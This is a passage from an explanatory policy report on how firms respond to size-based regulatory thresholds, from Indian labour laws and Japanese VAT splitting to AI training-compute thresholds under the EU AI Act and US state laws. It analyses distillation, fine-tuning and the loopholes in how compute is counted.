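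They extended the French model by letting each firm choose both how many workers to employ and how many to report. They assumed that each additional worker is harder to hide, since an owner can send a few people out the back door when an inspector arrives, but not hundreds. In the model, firms well above the threshold therefore all hide about the same small number. Hiding five workers makes a firm of 14 look like a firm of 9, but barely changes the apparent size of a firm of 1,000. So they ignored the distorted counts between 8 and 20 workers and compared the smallest firms with those far above the threshold.

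They estimated that the rules raise the cost of each worker by 35%. When they ignored misreporting, and so treated false headcounts as true, the estimate was 101%. The method can detect only costs that grow with the workforce, because a fixed cost would look like misreporting. Some of the false figures may also have come from the census staff, who had to fill in an extra form for each establishment with ten or more workers.

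India's most controversial labour law requires establishments with more than 100 workers to get government permission before laying anyone off. The estimate at that threshold was only 3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number of formal duties does not explain the contrast very well, and Amirapu and Gechter suspect corruption. Some safety rules are so old that almost any factory breaks one. They required earthen pots of water where a water cooler would do, and red buckets of sand instead of fire extinguishers. An inspector could therefore threaten nearly any owner with a fine and ask for a bribe.

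Several comparisons support this explanation:

- Government-owned establishments, which inspectors have less opportunity to extort, showed no significant cost.
- The estimate was 102% for private businesses whose owners belonged to Scheduled Tribes and 89% for Scheduled Castes, both officially recognised disadvantaged groups, but 33% for owners outside any disadvantaged group. The law is the same for all of them.
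- States that had limited inspectors' powers, for example to one visit a year, had lower costs. Across 21 states and territories, one standard deviation more of such reforms went with a cost about half a standard deviation lower.
- States with more corruption had higher costs.

These correlations come from a small number of states that differ in many other ways, and Amirapu and Gechter call the evidence suggestive. It does show that the cost of crossing a threshold, F in the ammonia example, depends on how officials behave as well as on what the law requires. More inspection would probably reduce avoidance in France, where officials don't check the employer's own figure, but more visits by the same inspectors in India could increase it.

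### Japanese companies that divided themselves

A firm that wants to keep growing can also split. When Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in April 1989, it gave small businesses a simpler way to calculate what they owed. A business normally pays the tax it collects on its sales minus the tax it paid on its purchases. A business with annual sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could instead assume its taxed purchases were 80% of its sales, and so pay 0.6% of sales.

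The shortcut was generous to any business that bought less than that. If v is the share of sales that a business adds itself, its yearly gain is

0.03 × sales × (v − 0.20).

For a typical manufacturer, v was about 35%. At sales of 500 million yen, the gain was 2.25 million yen, or $15,000. A company with sales of one billion yen gained nothing, but if it split into two companies with sales of 500 million yen each, they would gain 4.5 million yen in total.

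Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, studied this with a yearly survey of listed Japanese companies that names their domestic subsidiaries, about 14,800 corporations a year. Between 1988 and 1990, the number of corporations just below 500 million yen rose, after allowing for other changes in the economy. Onji estimated that the tax influenced 10.7 to 12.7% of the subsidiaries created between July 1988 and March 1991. Most of the response came within 18 months of the law taking effect. A gain of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to prompt it, mainly in the smaller groups.

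The bunching method can miss businesses that split, but here splitting produced a visible cluster just below the threshold. The tax gain rises with sales up to the threshold, so a group gains most by keeping each company's sales just under it. An ammonia operator who splits one system into two has no such reason to fill each to 9,999 pounds.

Tax-motivated splitting cost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990, only 3.4% of the revenue it lost through its favourable treatment of small businesses. Nearly all the rest went to businesses that had not split to get it. Groups often separated their transport divisions, which already ran fairly independently, so the reorganisation probably wasted little. Onji treats the 22 billion yen as an upper limit on that waste, since a company would not spend more on splitting than it saved in tax.

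Japan's tax also let business customers reclaim the tax on purchases from unregistered sellers. In most other countries with a value-added tax, they usually need an invoice from a registered seller, so a firm that supplies other businesses may lose orders if it stays small enough to avoid registering. The rule does not deter shops and others that sell to the public. Despite this deterrent, researchers have found firms in several countries managing their turnover to stay below value-added tax thresholds.

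### Rules against splitting

The law usually deals with splitting by counting related companies together. Under a *common-control test*, companies that the same people own or direct are treated as one. American air-permit rules do this for equipment on adjoining land. *Consolidated accounts* can do the same for sales. They combine a parent company with its subsidiaries and leave out sales between them, so three sister companies that each sell 400 million yen of goods to outsiders have consolidated sales of 1.2 billion yen.

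Japan's lawmakers foresaw splitting and included a common-control test. Whether a spun-off company counted as separate from its parent depended on who had provided its capital, who owned its shares and what it did. According to Onji, companies could easily arrange a spin-off to pass the test, which did not cover sole proprietors. The wave of new subsidiaries happened while this rule was in force, so a common-control test does little if its criteria are easy to satisfy on paper.

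Most of the French duties apply to each company separately, although courts have extended a few to whole groups. Garicano and colleagues found the break at 50 employees both in independent firms and in subsidiaries, so splitting cannot explain all of it. When they added subsidiaries together by group, the break was weaker, which may mean that some groups had divided their staff to stay under the threshold. They also found no surge of new firms with 45 to 49 employees, but this is limited evidence against splitting, because a firm of 50 that divides in half creates companies of 25, and most new firms are small anyway. Splitting also has drawbacks in France. Each company needs separate accounts, the owner must show that it operates independently, and the group's managers lose some control.

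Regulators can also measure size over a longer period, so that a brief dip does not bring an exemption. Japan used a company's sales from two years earlier. In France, the works council duty began once a firm had been at or above the threshold for at least 12 months in the previous three years. A firm could have avoided the duty by stopping at 11 months, but Askenazy and colleagues found no cluster of firms there. The rule may have made this unattractive, or firms may not have bothered to manage a count that nobody checked.

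Averaging also makes the count harder to verify. In one French dispute over whether a firm owed its staff a profit-sharing payment for 2005, the works council's auditor calculated 50.31 employees for November 2004, and the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. They disagreed by similarly small amounts about two other months. Workers went to court in 2009, and France's highest civil court accepted the works council's figures in June 2017.

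None of these studies compares the same firms with and without an anti-splitting or averaging rule, so little is known about how much such rules reduce avoidance.

### Which quantities are easiest to change

How firms respond depends on what the threshold counts and on which record officials or outsiders actually use.

| Measured quantity | Reducing it for real | Misreporting it | Dividing it |
|---|---|---|---|
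| Ammonia in a process | Fairly cheap in a new plant, expensive in an old one | Possible until an inspector checks the system | Needs physically separate systems |
| Potential to emit | Often needs only a tighter permit limit | Hard, because it rests on an engineering calculation | Hard on one site under common control |
| Employees in France | Expensive, because the firm gives up output | Cheap on the tax form, risky in payroll records | Possible, but costly to run |
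| Sales in Japan | Expensive, because the firm gives up business | Possible by booking sales to a smaller affiliate | Cheap where a division already runs separately |

The studies measure different things, so their results are only roughly comparable. Ozaltun and colleagues estimate that air permits draw plants down to 100 tons from as high as 163, which is 63% above the threshold. French firms come down to 49 employees from as high as 66, about a third above the threshold, and much of that change may exist only on tax forms. The larger response to air permits makes sense, since a lower permit limit often costs a plant little, while a firm that turns away its fiftieth worker loses what that person would have produced.

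Shrinking to get below a threshold is worthwhile only for firms fairly close to it, but splitting may work for a business of almost any size if it can keep adding companies. One Japanese producer of television advertisements split into four companies, which together could have sales of up to two billion yen while each stayed under a threshold of 500 million.

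## Compute thresholds in AI law and training runs sized below them

Engineers calculate training compute, like a plant's potential to emit, usually before the activity begins, and the result depends on what the rules include. The European Union and three American states now attach duties to training compute. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 51* (the AI Act's classification rule as it stood in July 2026) and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For the states, it uses AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025, a database copy of the statute), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

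| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
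| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model and incident reports within 15 days; for large frontier developers, also a published safety framework | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours; large frontier developers also file a statement of ownership and share the state's costs | From January 2027 |
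| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | Filings from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 |

Most of the American duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that also have more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer above 10²⁶ has to publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to the large developers and are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

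*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first real example of a compute threshold. According to *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Anthropic's co-founder Clark, the order required companies to report models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the states kept the 10²⁶ threshold in their own laws. New York's governor signed an overhauled version of the state's law in March 2026 that closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

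### How firm the European lines are

The 10²³ FLOP figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act itself. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The figure is also only an indication that a model is general-purpose. An unusually versatile model trained with less compute can still qualify, and a chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does not. A developer would therefore gain little certainty by keeping a training run just below 10²³ FLOP.

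The Act's 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption. A provider above it can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence, and the extra duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safety measures, because the Commission regards those as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that the risk is absent. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

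These exceptions weaken the notch. A developer at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might avoid the duties without shrinking its model, and one at 9 × 10²⁴ might face them anyway. Avoiding the duties with a model slightly above the threshold probably becomes easier each year, since the Commission compares the model with the best ones available at the time and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

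For a typical language model, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6ND.

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of *active parameters*, meaning those the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of training *tokens*, the words and parts of words into which developers split their data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6.

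With 100 billion active parameters, the EU's upper threshold allows

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 16.7 trillion tokens.

The same model could train on 167 trillion tokens before reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer with that much compute would probably choose a larger model. One with 500 billion active parameters would reach the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens.

Training compute scales with a model's parameter count times its training tokens, so a small model can exceed a threshold that a larger one does not. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the EU's lower threshold. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is under it.

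The Commission gives the formula for *dense* models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models contain many specialised blocks and use only a few at a time. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token needs about as much training compute as a dense model with 100 billion parameters. Using its total number of parameters in the formula would make the estimate ten times too high.

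Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, as in the calculation for Nvidia's A100 chip, by multiplying chip time by peak speed and by the share of that speed the chips achieved. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 10²³ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the estimate would be about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP.

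### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Under all three American laws, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which the model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

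The amounts in the table are for a hypothetical project near the EU threshold.

| Use of compute | Amount, 10²⁴ FLOP | EU, 10²⁵ threshold | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.5 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.8 | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded material | 1.2 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | 0.9 | Does not count if only the lessons carry over | Not mentioned |
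| Evaluations and safety tests | 0.3 | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Total | 11.7 | 10.5 | 9.3 on the narrowest reading |

The project is above the EU threshold under the Commission's rule but would be below it under the American wording. The American threshold is ten times higher, so the difference would matter there for a project ten times the size. The state laws list what the total must include but don't exclude anything else, so a court could decide that synthetic data also counts.

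Under the guidelines, a provider that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count compute spent on publicly available synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. The guidelines do not limit this exception to data that others produced, so a provider might lower its compute total by publishing synthetic data it generated.

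The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but any compute that directly adjusts the model's parameters counts. The general rule also seems to cover the compute used to generate the model's answers during this training. Compute used to train a separate model to score those answers does not count.

Deciding whether compute from a failed run counts toward the total takes some judgement. If the developer abandons the run and starts again from nothing, using only what it learned, the failed run's compute appears not to count. If the developer restarts from parameters saved during the failed run, the compute used to produce those parameters counts.

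For its lower threshold, the EU counts only compute that directly adjusts parameters. Public estimates are often narrower still. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, they typically cover only the final pre-training run, so a model with a published estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ could exceed 10²⁵ by the Commission's count.

### Who reports and who can check

In the EU, a provider should estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider should track compute for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission if the total exceeds or will exceed the threshold.

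The American laws do not require developers to file a compute figure or prescribe a method for calculating one. In California and New York, a developer becomes subject to the law once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. In California, though, the public may first learn of the run from the report that accompanies the model's release. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed ownership statements, so a developer's absence should at least be noticeable.

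None of these laws requires developers to prove in advance that they are below the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ threshold. OSHA, by contrast, told the owner of the half-empty ammonia tank to be ready to demonstrate the quantity at all times. The EU comes closest to OSHA's approach, because its lower threshold covers most models near the upper one. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, including the compute used in training, and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose systemic risk, so the office may know less about them. Their developers also face a bigger jump in duties at 10²⁵.

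Illinois's auditors will have access to a developer's internal material only if it is already a large frontier developer. The French system, in which works councils appoint auditors, has the same weakness, since a firm that understates its size may have no council.

Employees could fill part of this gap by reporting violations. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against staff who do so, but only if they are responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents. These staff may not know how long the chips ran.

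By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify them.

### A smaller run

A developer planning a training run slightly above a compute threshold can make the run smaller, count less of its compute or divide it into stages. Making the run smaller actually reduces the compute used, but it produces a weaker model.

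Suppose the developer plans to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula, the run would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20% over the EU threshold. If the developer stops at 15 trillion tokens, the run takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves a 10% margin below the threshold for fine-tuning and other work.

Researchers measure the effect on quality by the model's *loss*, the average error when it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla fit after one of the models:

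L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The first term is the unpredictability of language, which no amount of training removes. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more data. With N fixed at 100 billion, the second term is about 0.074. Cutting the data from 20 to 15 trillion tokens raises the third term from 0.0775 to 0.0840, so the total loss rises by about 0.0065, or 0.35%.

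That percentage understates the smaller run's disadvantage, because most of the total is an irreducible 1.69. The increase is about 4% of the remaining 0.151.

The next table repeats the calculation for larger planned training runs, assuming that the developer stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The savings are based on Clark's estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $10.4 million at 2024 prices. The estimate assumes $2 per chip-hour and adds 50% for bugs and faulty runs.

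| Planned compute, FLOP | Planned tokens | Increase in loss from stopping at 9 × 10²⁴ | Compute cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 20 trillion | 0.0065 (0.35%) | $3 million |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 33 trillion | 0.017 (0.9%) | $11 million |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 83 trillion | 0.032 (1.8%) | $43 million |
| 10²⁶ | 167 trillion | 0.041 (2.3%) | $95 million |

The lower rows understate the sacrifice, since a developer with that much compute would normally build a larger model as well.

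These figures are illustrative. The DeepMind team trained its models on at most 500 billion tokens, so applying the fit to 15 trillion means extrapolating thirtyfold. The fit also describes dense models and the data and algorithms of 2022. Developers now select their data more carefully and use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without a matching fall in its loss on ordinary text. A developer could therefore cut pre-training, keep the reinforcement learning and lose less capability than the formula implies.

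Over time, better algorithms also let a smaller training run match a larger one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites pre-2025 research that found algorithmic improvements were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from just under four months earlier.

A small rise in loss may occasionally matter more than it appears to. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring method. Either way, a developer that keeps a training run below a threshold cannot be sure in advance which abilities the model will lack.

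### Which developers would stop short

The developer weighs the loss from training a weaker model against F, the cost of the duties above the threshold. The laws contain no estimate of F. If, for illustration, the EU's duties occupied ten specialists at $300,000 a year each, F would be $3 million a year. That is about a quarter of the $12.5 million that Clark's prices imply for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 3% of the cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

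The value of a slightly better model depends on how much the developer sells. If stopping below the threshold cost a developer 1% of its sales, a company selling $50 million of AI services a year would lose $500,000 but save $3 million in compliance and $3 million in compute. A company selling $10 billion would lose $100 million. In the terms of the ammonia example, k is far larger for the second company, so it would cut a much narrower range of planned training runs down to the threshold.

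Smaller developers near 10²⁵ are therefore the most likely to bunch, and there could be a fair number of them. Clark wrote in 2024 that probably few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but many had spent over $10 million, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate more companies than it expected. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

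The American thresholds give developers less reason to stay below them. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue avoids only the lighter duties by staying under 10²⁶. For a larger developer, $3 million a year is at most 0.6% of revenue. California's legislators found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so they were doing much of the work the law requires. A company prepared to break the law would weigh the penalties instead, and the American ones are modest. California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to the California State Assembly. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

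Leading companies have almost no reason to keep their best models below a threshold that those models exceed several times over. They would have to give up most of the compute that makes the models competitive, and customers could switch to a rival that had not cut back. A company with one model above 10²⁶ also gains less by keeping a second model below it, because the company already needs a safety framework and staff to run it, and would avoid only the work specific to the second model. In the EU, the duties apply to each model, so a large company could still save some effort by keeping a cheaper product under 10²⁵.

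Few developers have had to make this choice at the American threshold so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As compute gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford training runs that reach the threshold, including some for which compliance is a noticeable expense.

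Expected changes in the law may also discourage bunching. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure, but that it had not committed to doing so. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A developer that expects the threshold to rise soon has less reason to weaken a model to stay under it. If the threshold rises and a cluster of models below 10²⁵ then disappears, that would be good evidence that developers had been responding to the old threshold.

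### A narrower count

A reporting response doesn't make the model worse. The Commission lets providers use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer in the example could train on all 20 trillion tokens, use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and report 9.3 × 10²⁴, and the true total would still be within 30% of the reported figure.

Choosing the low figure on purpose would violate the best-judgement condition, but an outsider would find that hard to prove because, before training, it is uncertain how long the run will take and how efficiently the chips will work. After training, the developer can use its logs to calculate the total much more accurately, and a regulator that saw the logs could check the original estimate. Providers also have to document their assumptions.

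Because of the margin, others also cannot tell whether a training run with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP was above or below the threshold. An ammonia plant that reports 9,800 pounds attracts attention because it is 2% below its threshold, but a 2% difference means very little for a training run because it is well within the margin.

Developers have more room to lower their reported compute by how they classify training runs than by how they do the arithmetic. For example, a developer may describe a large run as exploratory research and leave it out of the total if only the lessons went into the final model. This will often be correct, but to check it, an inspector would have to trace whether any parameters or private synthetic data from the research were reused, which takes much more work than checking a chip count.

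### A run divided into stages

Pausing a training run does not reset its compute count. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, both before and after release. If a developer stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, sells the model for six months and then adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the duties begin. The American laws likewise add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. Splitting training into stages can therefore delay the duties but not remove them, at least while one company does all the work. The EU applies a separate rule when another company modifies the model.

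Pausing a run below the threshold does not always delay the legal duties. The EU requires notice once a provider knows that its total compute will pass 10²⁵, and California's and New York's definitions include compute that the developer intends to use. A written plan to resume the run would therefore trigger the duties at the first stage. Without one, a regulator would have trouble distinguishing a planned pause from a later decision to resume.

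Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over computers in several places, does not change how much compute counts toward a legal threshold, but it can make that amount harder for an outsider to observe.

Separate pre-training runs produce separate totals. A developer could train one model for programming and another for general questions, each with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and offer both through one service. If it combined their parameters into a single model, the guidelines would require it to add the two totals, but they contain no similar rule for models that work side by side. Splitting the compute this way reduces quality. According to the Chinchilla fit, a single model of the same size trained with all 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have a loss about 0.015 lower than either of the two, although specialisation might make up some of the difference.

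## Distillation, fine-tuning and other capability gains outside the count

When a developer trains two models separately, each has its own compute total, even if one learned much of what it can do from the other. This happens in distillation, where a *student* model trains on the outputs of a usually larger *teacher* model.

### How distillation works

A typical project has four steps:

1. The developer trains a teacher, or pays for access to one that another company runs.
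2. The teacher answers a large number of questions or continues a large number of texts, and the developer saves the results.
3. The developer trains the student to produce the same results.
4. The developer tests the student and may train it further on particular tasks.

The student learns faster than it would from ordinary text, partly because the developer can throw away the teacher's bad answers. A developer with full access to the teacher can also save the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Ordinary text has only one next word after "the plant stores its ammonia in a", but a teacher might give "tank" 60%, "vessel" 25% and "cylinder" 5%, so a single example shows the student several words that would fit and how likely each one is.

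In an early demonstration of distillation, a student model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to a 2025 article by the research institute Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind.

### A worked count

The models in this example are hypothetical. The teacher has 200 billion active parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula, 6ND. The student has 50 billion active parameters and trains on 25 trillion tokens, so its own training takes

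6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The teacher wrote 10 trillion of the student's tokens. Writing a token takes only the prediction part of the formula, 2 operations per parameter, so generating the data took

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the total includes | FLOP | Position against the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | Under |
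| The same, plus generating the data | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | Over |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 3.55 × 10²⁵ | Over |

Each of these totals is open to reasonable objections. The first leaves out the source of much of the student's ability. The last adds the teacher's full 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to every student's total, even if the student trained on only a few thousand of the teacher's answers, and it counts a teacher with ten students ten times. The middle total rises with how much the student takes from the teacher, but it leaves out the compute that made the teacher's answers worth copying.

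### Why developers distil

Developers would distil models even if no law had a compute threshold, because small models are cheaper and faster to run. The hypothetical teacher needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token generated, and the student needs a quarter of that. If customers use 100 trillion tokens a year, using the student saves 3 × 10²⁵ operations a year, more than it took to train the teacher. Epoch AI describes distillation as increasingly standard practice at the leading companies. Meta, for example, distilled the small and medium-sized versions of Llama 4 from a larger model called Behemoth.

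A distilled model's small size is not by itself a sign of avoidance. Its developer probably chose the size to suit a phone, a particular chip or a price, and most such models would be below the threshold anyway. There would be more reason to suspect avoidance if, for example, a student model fell just under the threshold although a slightly larger one would have sold better.

### How the laws treat the student

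The European Commission's guidelines use the middle total. A provider can leave out the compute that trained the teacher, but it must count the compute that generated the training data, unless the data are public. The example student's total would therefore be 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold.

This count is difficult when the teacher belongs to another company, which may not publish the model's number of active parameters. If the student's developer assumed that the teacher had 100 billion active parameters instead of 200 billion, the estimated compute for generating the data would halve and the total would be 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

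A student of the provider's own systemic-risk model might also count as a later stage of that model, in which case its teacher's duties could apply to it whatever its own total. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, but they don't settle whether such a student is a new model. The example student has a large training run of its own, so a provider could argue that it is.

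The American laws are less specific. California's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts the original training run and any material modifications the developer later makes to "a preceding foundation model." A student that starts from fresh parameters is not obviously a modification of its teacher. If both models in the example used ten times as much compute, the student's own training would take 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would probably fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶. New York and Illinois use the same approach.

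*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. In California this would avoid only some of the duties, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a large enough model, even if it never sells that model. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that a large frontier developer's safety framework must also address risks from using its models internally, and that California requires a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. However, the developer must publish a report on a new model only when it releases a frontier model, so it could sell the student without publishing a report.

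The EU's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, although some duties, such as notifying the Commission, can apply before training is complete. The Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others. It is debatable whether producing training data for another model qualifies.

Distillation by a different company leaves a wider gap in the rules. The company training the student model may never have trained a model above any threshold, and the American laws would then impose no duties on it.

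### New York's distillation clause

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. The first would apply the duties to a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the teacher has been released. The developer would then gain nothing by making the student slightly smaller. Without a lower limit, though, the rule would also cover a tiny model built to run on a phone.

New York's legislature passed a version of this rule with a lower limit. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the original RAISE bill defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of over $5 million. At the 2024 prices that Clark used, $5 million buys about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the bill would have covered distilled models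 trained with as little as about a twentieth of the main threshold's compute.

It would still have missed models distilled from any teacher model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations. Both dollar limits would also have exempted larger models as compute became cheaper, since halving the price would have doubled the compute a developer could buy for $5 million.

The distillation clause never took effect, because Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 with amendments that replaced its definition of a frontier model with California's, which has no such clause. Gluck says the amendments brought the two laws closer together but gives no separate reason for dropping distillation. Federal law may omit it too, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal bill largely follows the state laws' definitions.

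The second repair would lower the threshold for distilled models by the factor by which distillation reduces compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos put at up to ten. With a factor of ten, the EU threshold for such a model would be 10²⁴ FLOP. That factor comes partly from students about a tenth of their teacher's size, but a smaller student is often somewhat weaker. In their chart of distilled and ordinary models with the same performance, the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be over the threshold if it were lowered by a factor of ten, but under it if it were lowered by a factor of 2.5.

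In two related techniques, a developer uses trained models to speed up the reinforcement learning of a new one. In *kickstarting*, the student learns from teacher models but can surpass them. In one experiment, the student matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth as many steps. *Reincarnation* reuses earlier models in a similar way. It saved a factor of 10 to 15 in matching the previous model, but only 2 to 5 in beating it.

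A special threshold for distilled models would require defining how much training on a teacher model's output makes a model distilled. Public text already includes AI-written material, so a model can learn from other models without its developer intending it.

### Fine-tuning by another company

The Commission adds the compute a provider spends on its own fine-tuning to the model's total compute. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Work done on the original provider's behalf counts as that provider's own, so a provider can't keep fine-tuning out of the total by hiring a contractor.

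Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another independently adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which would have triggered the duties if the first company had done all the work. But the second company added only 31%, so it does not count as a provider, and the first company's total stays at 8 × 10²⁴. If the second company had added 3 × 10²⁴, or 37.5%, it would have become a provider. The guidelines would then appear to include the original training compute, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵.

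A company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on systemic-risk duties for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the original used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the ordinary limit would have been 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

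The Commission reasoned that a modification this large can be expected to change the model significantly and create risks the original provider could not have foreseen. It set the threshold as a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. It acknowledged that few modifications may reach one third now and described the rule as mainly meant for the future.

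California's statute is ambiguous about the same situation. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵. The definition of a frontier model seems to include both amounts, which would put the model over 10²⁶. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10²⁶ operations itself. A court could conclude that the model is a frontier model but that neither company is a frontier developer.

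Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning toward the 2023 US executive order's compute threshold only when it used more than 15% of the compute spent training the original model. They wanted to separate disguised retraining from ordinary adaptation, which typically uses less than 1%. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, which is too many for any regulator to track.

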